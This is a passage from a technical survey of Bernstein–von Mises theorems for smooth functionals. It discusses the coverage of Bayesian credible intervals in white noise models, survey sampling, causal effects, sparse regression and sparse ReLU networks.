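Iain Johnstone's 2010 analysis covers these functionals. A functional is *bounded* if $\sum_i a_i^2$ is finite. The average over a region is bounded because its weights fall roughly like $1/i$. As $n$ grows, every $w_i$ tends to 1 and the late terms contribute little, so the Bayesian and frequentist variances both approach $\sum_i a_i^2/n$, the variance of the MLE, whatever the true function is.

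For the posterior to be centred at the MLE, the truth must also suit the prior. In units of $1/\sqrt n$, shrinkage biases the posterior mean towards zero by

$$\sqrt n\,\sum_i a_i(1-w_i)\theta_i ,$$

and this sum has to vanish. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals when $a_i=1/i$ and $\tau_i=1/i$.

| True means $\theta_i$ | Coverage at $n=10{,}000$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| $i^{-3/2}$, all positive | 95% | 95% |
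| $i^{-1}$, random signs | 95% | 95% |
| $i^{-1}$, all positive | 77% | 77% |
| $i^{-3/4}$, all positive | 1% | 0% |

Means of size $1/i$ are exactly the size that is typical under the prior, but coverage depends on their signs. The signs are independent under the prior, so the small biases in the coefficients nearly cancel. When every sign matches that of $a_i$, the biases add up to 1.2 posterior standard deviations.

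### The value at a point

The value of the function at one point is not a bounded functional, because the weights $a_i$ do not shrink. For the $r$th derivative at a point they grow like $i^r$, with $r=0$ for the value itself. Let the prior variances be $\tau_i^2=i^{-2m}$, so that a larger $m$ means a smoother function, with $2m>2r+1$. Both variances now depend mainly on coefficients near $i=n^{1/(2m)}$, where the prior and the data have comparable influence. Replacing the sums by integrals gives Johnstone's limit for the sampling variance divided by the posterior variance:

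$$\frac{\int_0^\infty x^{2r}(1+x^{2m})^{-2}\,dx}{\int_0^\infty x^{2r}(1+x^{2m})^{-1}\,dx}=1-\frac{2r+1}{2m}.$$

For the value of a function with a Brownian motion prior, $r=0$ and $m=1$, so the ratio is $1/2$. The other half of the posterior variance is the squared bias expected under the prior. The coverage therefore depends on the bias as it did for a single Gaussian mean with $\tau=\sigma$. More data do not remove the problem, as was also true of Freedman's squared error.

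### The semiparametric theorem

In a *semiparametric* model, as Castillo describes it, the quantity of interest is a (usually finite-dimensional) aspect of a typically infinite-dimensional parameter. The standard theorem for such models comes from Castillo and Rousseau's *A Bernstein-von Mises theorem for smooth functionals in semiparametric models* (2015). Here $\eta$ is the whole parameter, $\eta_0$ is its true value and $\ell_n$ is the log-likelihood.

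The posterior must concentrate near $\eta_0$. There, the log-likelihood must be nearly quadratic and the functional nearly linear:

$$\ell_n(\eta)-\ell_n(\eta_0)\approx-\frac n2\|\eta-\eta_0\|^2+\sqrt n\,W_n(\eta-\eta_0),\qquad \psi(\eta)\approx\psi(\eta_0)+\langle\dot\psi,\eta-\eta_0\rangle .$$

The norm measures distance by Fisher information, $W_n$ is a noise term that is linear in its argument, and $\dot\psi$ is the gradient of the functional. This gradient is called the *least favourable direction* because the data carry less information about $\psi$ along it than along any other straight path through $\eta_0$.

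The remaining condition is on the prior $\Pi$, which must barely change when shifted a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ in that direction. For every fixed $t$,

$$\frac{\int e^{\ell_n(\eta-t\dot\psi/\sqrt n)}\,d\Pi(\eta)}{\int e^{\ell_n(\eta)}\,d\Pi(\eta)}\longrightarrow1 ,$$

with both integrals over the region where the posterior concentrates. The posterior of $\sqrt n(\psi(\eta)-\hat\psi)$ then approaches $N(0,\|\dot\psi\|^2)$, where $\hat\psi$ is an estimator with the smallest possible limiting variance, and credible intervals for $\psi$ have correct coverage.

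The classical proof needed a prior that is nearly flat in every direction, while this one needs flatness only along $\dot\psi$. In the white noise example, the shift subtracts $ta_i/\sqrt n$ from each $\theta_i$. With $a_i=\theta_i=\tau_i=1/i$, this changes the log-prior density of each coefficient by about $t/\sqrt n$. Roughly the first $\sqrt n$ coefficients matter, so the total change is of order $t$ and does not vanish as $n$ grows. If the changes had random signs, they would partly cancel, and the total would be only of order $tn^{-1/4}$.

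### Bias from a good prior

If the ratio of integrals behaves like $e^{\mu_nt}$ instead of approaching 1, the posterior is still normal with the right width, but its centre is off by $\mu_n/\sqrt n$. A simulation in *Defensive Model Expansion for Robust Bayesian Inference* (2025) produced this kind of error. It drew data from a linear regression with five covariates, put a Gaussian process prior on the regression function, and estimated the coefficients of that function's best linear approximation. With two common kernels, the posterior variance approached the correct value as the sample grew, but the estimates remained highly biased even in very large samples. Adding a linear term to one of the kernels made the results agree with the theorem.

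A prior can cause this bias precisely because it estimates the whole function well. Castillo and Rousseau give an example in which the unknown is a smooth, increasing probability density and the prior is a histogram with a random number of bins. The posterior settles on about $(n/\log n)^{1/3}$ bins, which suits the density. But consider an average of the density with a rough weight function, whose roughness is described by an exponent $\alpha>0$, with smaller $\alpha$ meaning rougher. With $K$ bins, the bias in units of $1/\sqrt n$ is of order

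$$\sqrt n\,K^{-1-\alpha}.$$

For $K$ near $n^{1/3}$, this grows without limit when $\alpha<1/2$, so the coverage tends to zero. A histogram with about $n/(\log n)^2$ bins would remove the bias. With a million observations, that means roughly 5,000 bins rather than roughly 40. Castillo and Rousseau call the problem a "semiparametric curse of adaptation".

### A survey in which the sampling probabilities matter

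Sometimes a simple frequentist estimator works where natural priors fail. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, consider a survey that selects a person with characteristics $X$ with known probability $g(X)$. Let $R=1$ if the survey selects the person, and let $Y$ be a yes-or-no answer, which the analyst sees only if $R=1$. Given $X$, selection and answer are independent. The target is $\psi=E(Y)$, the share of "yes" answers in the whole population. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* weights each answer by the inverse of its selection probability:

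$$\hat\psi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{R_iY_i}{g(X_i)} .$$

Its expectation is exactly $\psi$, because averaging $R$ given $X$ gives $g(X)$, which cancels the denominator. If $g$ stays above a positive constant, the error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, no matter how irregularly the answers depend on $X$.

A Bayesian puts a prior on $q(X)$, the probability of a "yes" given $X$. The selection probabilities $g$ appear in the likelihood only in a factor that does not involve $q$, so that factor cancels from the posterior for $q$. The posterior therefore does not depend on $g$ unless the prior on $q$ does.

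Suppose $g$ switches between $1/4$ and $3/4$ on strips so thin that hardly any contains two people. Ritov and colleagues compare the case where $q=5/8$ everywhere with the case where $q=g$. In both cases, half the people are selected and five-eighths of those selected answer "yes", so the data look the same to anyone who ignores $g$. But the population share is $5/8$ when $q$ is constant and $1/2$ when $q=g$. With 10,000 people, an analyst who assumes that $q$ is constant gets an interval of about $0.625\pm0.013$, which misses the true share in almost every sample when $q=g$. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator has a standard error of about 0.01, so it easily distinguishes the two cases.

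Ritov and colleagues construct a prior that depends on $g$ and nearly reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The same prior gives inconsistent estimates of other quantities, such as the share of "yes" answers among people with a high selection probability. An analyst who plans to estimate several quantities from one posterior therefore can't rely on a prior built for one of them.

A Bayesian can reasonably reply that $q$ and $g$ have no reason to vary together on thousands of tiny strips. If $q$ is smooth enough to follow a parametric model, the posterior does satisfy the Bernstein–von Mises theorem and beats the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. But unrelated objects can be strongly correlated by accident. Ritov and colleagues took two unrelated pictures of 367 by 300 pixels from a software package, added noise to one and estimated the original's weighted sum, using the other picture as weights.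 The prior treated pixels as independent, with roughly the correct mean and variance. The posterior mean was closer to the true picture than the noisy version was, yet it estimated the weighted sum with a root-mean-square error of 19.01, against 1.04 for the noisy picture. Almost all of this error was bias, which exceeded 20 posterior standard deviations.

### Correcting the posterior for a treatment effect

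The survey problem also arises in medicine. Let $A=1$ for patients who receive a treatment and $A=0$ for the rest, and let $\pi(X)$ be the probability that a patient with characteristics $X$ is treated. The *average treatment effect* is the mean difference between the outcomes patients would have with and without treatment. If $X$ includes everything that influences both treatment and outcome, this effect equals the average of $\mu_1(X)-\mu_0(X)$, where $\mu_a(X)$ is the expected outcome for patients with characteristics $X$ and $A=a$.

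*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh et al., 2026) studies networks such as TabPFN, which are trained on synthetic data sets drawn from a prior to approximate Bayesian inference. This implicit prior can give more weight to scenarios with little *confounding*, where patients who get the treatment hardly differ from those who don't. The data do not correct this weighting, so the estimated effect can stay biased however many patients the data set contains.

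The remedy is to correct each posterior draw instead of changing the prior. The analyst draws $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $\pi$ from the posterior, draws random weights $W_i$ that sum to 1, and computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^nW_i\left[\mu_1(X_i)-\mu_0(X_i)+\frac{A_i-\pi(X_i)}{\pi(X_i)(1-\pi(X_i))}\big(Y_i-\mu_{A_i}(X_i)\big)\right].$$

The last term adds back the prediction errors, weighting a treated patient's error by $1/\pi$ and an untreated patient's by $-1/(1-\pi)$, much as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights the answers. The remaining bias is roughly the product of the errors in the outcome model and the treatment probabilities. If each error is of order $n^{-1/3}$, the product is of order $n^{-2/3}$, which is negligible compared with $1/\sqrt n$.

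Melnychuk and colleagues prove that a semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises theorem then holds approximately. In simulations with large samples, the corrected intervals matched those of a standard frequentist estimator. The theorem still requires some patients of every kind in both groups, and no correction can account for an unrecorded confounder. *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026) proves a similar theorem for mediation analysis, which asks how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

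### Proofs by Stein's method

Castillo and Rousseau's proof gives a limit but no error bound for a particular sample size. Rosa obtains one from *Stein's method*, which starts from the fact that a variable $Z$ has distribution $N(0,\sigma^2)$ exactly when

$$E\big[\sigma^2f'(Z)-Zf(Z)\big]=0$$

for all suitable functions $f$. The size of the left side therefore measures how far $Z$ is from normal. Rosa applies this to posterior draws of the functional and integrates by parts. Instead of shifting the prior by a small distance, the proof uses the rate at which the prior changes along a chosen direction. The resulting bound contains separate terms for errors in the centre and the variance, and for the posterior probability outside the region where the approximation holds.

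The term for the centre also identifies the bias from the prior, so the analyst can subtract it. One example is the sum of squares $\sum_i\theta_i^2$ of $d$ Gaussian means, with $n=1{,}000{,}000$, $d=10{,}000$ and a true value of 1. Under a flat prior, the posterior mean exceeds the unbiased estimate $\sum_i(\bar y_i^2-1/n)$ by $2d/n=0.02$, which is ten posterior standard deviations. Castillo and Rousseau proposed subtracting this constant. But if each mean has prior variance $1/10{,}000$, so that the expected sum of squares is 1, shrinkage already lowers the posterior mean by about 0.02. Subtracting the constant as well makes the interval fall below the true value.

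Rosa's correction uses the prior variances:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\Big[\theta_i^2+\frac{\theta_i(\bar y_i+\theta_i)}{n\tau_i^2}\Big]-\frac{2d}{n}.$$

With normal priors, the posterior mean of this quantity is exactly the unbiased estimate, whatever the $\tau_i$ are. Rosa also proves that Castillo and Rousseau's theorem for the constant correction under normal priors is not quite correct as stated. The new bounds still depend on posterior concentration, which has to be proved separately for each model. They use a weaker distance than total variation, but it is strong enough to establish the coverage of ordinary intervals.

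### Sparse regression with more variables than observations

A regression coefficient is a functional too. When $d>n$, a normal prior leaves much of the coefficient vector undetermined, but a prior that sets most coefficients to exactly zero can avoid this. A *spike-and-slab* prior first draws the number of non-zero coefficients, strongly favouring small numbers, then randomly selects which coefficients are non-zero. It draws their values from a continuous density (the slab) and sets the rest to zero (the spike).

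Li and Lu (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models*, prove a normal limit for six models, including logistic and Poisson regression. Let $S$ be the set of truly non-zero coefficients, $s$ its size and $b_0$ the smallest absolute value among them. The essential condition is a minimum signal,

$$n\,b_0^2\;\ge\;C\log d ,$$

for a sufficiently large constant $C$. The posterior probability of the correct set $S$ then tends to 1. Within $S$, the posterior approaches the normal distribution centred at the MLE that an analyst would compute after being told $S$ in advance, and all other coefficients are zero. The total variation error is at most the posterior probability of wrong sets plus the error of the normal approximation within $S$.

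The $\log d$ comes from searching through many candidate covariates. With 10,000 observations and covariates of variance 1, the standard error of a logistic coefficient is at least 0.02. Among 100,000 irrelevant covariates, the largest estimate would typically be about 4.4 standard errors from zero by chance, so a real coefficient has to be larger than that to be distinguished from them. In logistic regression, Li and Lu also require $s\le\log d$ and $s^2\log d\ll n$, whereas two earlier studies needed $s^3\log d\ll n$. Once the posterior concentrates on $S$, the normal approximation needs only $s^2\ll n$, the counterpart of Katsevich's $d^2$ condition. No small group of covariates may be close to collinear.

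The slab's influence on the posterior vanishes here, but the influence of the sparsity assumption does not, and credible intervals for weak coefficients can lose coverage as a result. Under Li and Lu's prior with $d=100{,}000$ and ten relevant covariates, the prior odds of including a particular additional covariate are below about one in a billion. If its true coefficient is two standard errors from zero, the posterior almost always excludes it. The 95% credible interval is then the single point zero, which misses the true value.

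Li and Lu therefore guarantee coverage only for signals above the threshold, and only when the model is well specified. They also note that finding the most probable set of covariates can be computationally infeasible. For linear regression with weak signals, *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) guarantees correct coverage only on average over the prior, and only if that prior is correct.

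### Sparse ReLU networks

Functionals also avoid the problem of different weights that give the same function, because they depend only on the function. Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, consider observations $Y_i=f_0(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$ with standard normal noise and fixed inputs $x_i$ in $p$ dimensions. The true function $f_0$ has smoothness $\alpha<p$, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has, and need not itself be a network. They fit a deep ReLU network with a spike-and-slab prior and prove that the posterior of the average $\psi(f)=\frac1n\sum_if(x_i)$ satisfies

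$$\sqrt n\,\big(\psi(f)-\hat\psi\big)\longrightarrow N(0,1),\qquad \hat\psi=\psi(f_0)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i .$$

The proof applies Castillo and Rousseau's theorem. For an average, shifting the function in the least favourable direction means adding a constant of order $1/\sqrt n$, which requires changing only the intercept of the network's final layer. The normal prior on that intercept is nearly flat over such a small distance.

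The centre $\hat\psi$ is the sample mean of the $Y_i$, so the limiting 95% interval is $\bar Y\pm1.96/\sqrt n$, which an analyst could compute without a network. The theorem therefore shows that this network prior does not spoil an easy inference. It would be more useful for a treatment effect, where we observe only one of each patient's two potential outcomes, and Wang and Ročková suggest extending it to that case.

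They also prove a normal limit with the correct variance for the average of $f(x_i)^2$, but only if $\alpha>p/2$. With ten inputs, the function needs more than about five derivatives. For an average with unequal weights $a(x_i)$, the final layer would have to reproduce the function $a$ from the features the earlier layers compute. Wang and Ročková leave open when this is possible.

Wang and Ročková's prior sets most weights below the final layer to exactly zero, whereas the experiments on trained networks use continuous priors on networks of fixed size. The number of non-zero weights grows like $n^{p/(2\alpha+p)}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is slower than $n$, and the depth grows like $\log n$. An extension chooses the width and the number of non-zero weights from the data, so the analyst does not need to know $\alpha$. The results also hold with a normal slab instead of a uniform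 one, but the proofs still rely on the exact zeros. Wang and Ročková prove their results for the exact posterior and leave its computation to future work.
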